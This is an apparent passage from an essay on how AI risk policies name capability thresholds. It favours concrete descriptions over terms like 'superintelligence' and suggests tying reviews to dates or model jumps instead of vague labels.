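Specific descriptions confuse people mainly when specialists shorten them into names, which the public doesn't need. "AI that could keep itself running if we all died" is longer than "self-sufficient AI", but anyone can understand it. "AI that can help an amateur start a pandemic" is clearer than "superintelligence" and probably more alarming.

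LawAI also observes that people define AI for different purposes, such as building it, studying its effects or regulating it, and that different terms may suit each. People could therefore use a general term to describe where AI is heading and specific terms to make decisions. A company could say in the introduction to its policy that it is preparing for superintelligence, then tie each precaution to a named ability. Staff would know from the general term that the list of abilities is unfinished and that they should keep adding to it, but nobody would have to decide whether a model was superintelligent before acting.

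This arrangement could fail if the rules used the word "superintelligence". If the company promised to review the thresholds "before superintelligence", people would again argue about when that is. The company could avoid this by setting a date for the review, or by requiring one whenever a new model clearly surpassed the last one it had assessed.
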